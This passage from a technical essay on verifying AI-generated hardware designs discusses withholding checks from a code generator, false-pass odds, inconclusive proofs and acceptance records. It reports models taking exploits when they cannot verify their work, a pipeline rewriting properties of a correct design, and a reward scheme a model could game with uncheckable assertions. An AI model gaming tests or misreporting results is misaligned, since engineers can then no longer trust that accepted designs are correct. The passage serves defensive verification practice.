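Once a generator has revised its code to pass a limited set of tests or assertions, they lose much of their value as evidence, while a full proof of equivalence loses much less. It therefore makes sense to give the generator counterexamples from the equivalence check and withhold other evidence. The withheld evidence could include fresh random tests, assertions by a different author, a run of a second tool, and a few extreme inputs with results that an engineer wrote down in advance (such as 65,535 for 40,000 plus 30,000 in a saturating 16-bit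 adder).

The HORIZON paper recommends a similar division for future benchmarks, which would give detailed feedback during repair and use hidden tests, independent models or equivalence checks for the final score. It cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs that runs the tests that decide the result only after the agent has submitted its work.

Suppose the loop with 500 attempts has a 39% chance of ending in a false pass, and a withheld check catches 99% of the faulty designs that get through. The chance of accepting a faulty design then falls to about 0.4%. This holds only if the withheld check runs once. If the engineer sends its counterexample back to the generator, the check becomes part of the loop, and the engineer needs a new withheld check for the final decision.

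Withholding a check may also make a model more likely to take shortcuts. In Thaman's longer tasks, exploits rose sharply at the first step whose result the models couldn't verify themselves. Thaman suggests this happened because they could no longer tell whether honest work had succeeded. Withheld checks therefore belong on a separate machine, not in a hidden folder that an agent might find.

### Inconclusive results and the acceptance record

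At the final gate, an inconclusive result should block acceptance until someone obtains a proof or signs a waiver. The report should also list it separately. If Tran's pipeline had distinguished "can't reach 255" from "didn't reach 255 in the ticks explored", it could have searched further instead of rewriting the properties of a correct counter.

Training needs a different rule, which is to leave out designs on which the checker reaches no verdict. Zou and colleagues do this for assertions in their main method. In a separate experiment, they gave inconclusive assertions a reward of 0.15 if the syntax was valid, to distinguish them from malformed ones. A model that can't find the right assertion could then collect 0.15 by writing one that the checker can't handle, although the paper doesn't report this happening. A reward of 0 would also cause a problem when the training program compares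 designs within a group, because a correct multiplier that is hard to prove would count as a failure and the model would learn to avoid it.

The final decision should leave a record that another engineer can check without trusting the generator or its summary. Zheng and colleagues likewise call for verification systems that produce independently checkable evidence. For each accepted design, the record should contain:

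- the exact version of the RTL and of every other file in the ownership table, with the owners' names;
- the tools, their versions and their settings;
- the verdict of each check, the outputs, inputs, clock ticks and timing corners it covered, and any certificate;
- every inconclusive result and waiver, with a reason and a signature;
- the number of attempts, the feedback the generator received, and how often each withheld check ran.

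Much of this takes little extra work. HORIZON already saves every accepted version with its test results and logs the rejected ones, so a script could count the attempts. If an engineer later reuses the saturating adder in a larger adder, the record will show whether the original proof assumed that the carry-in is always 0, and so whether the equivalence check has to run again.
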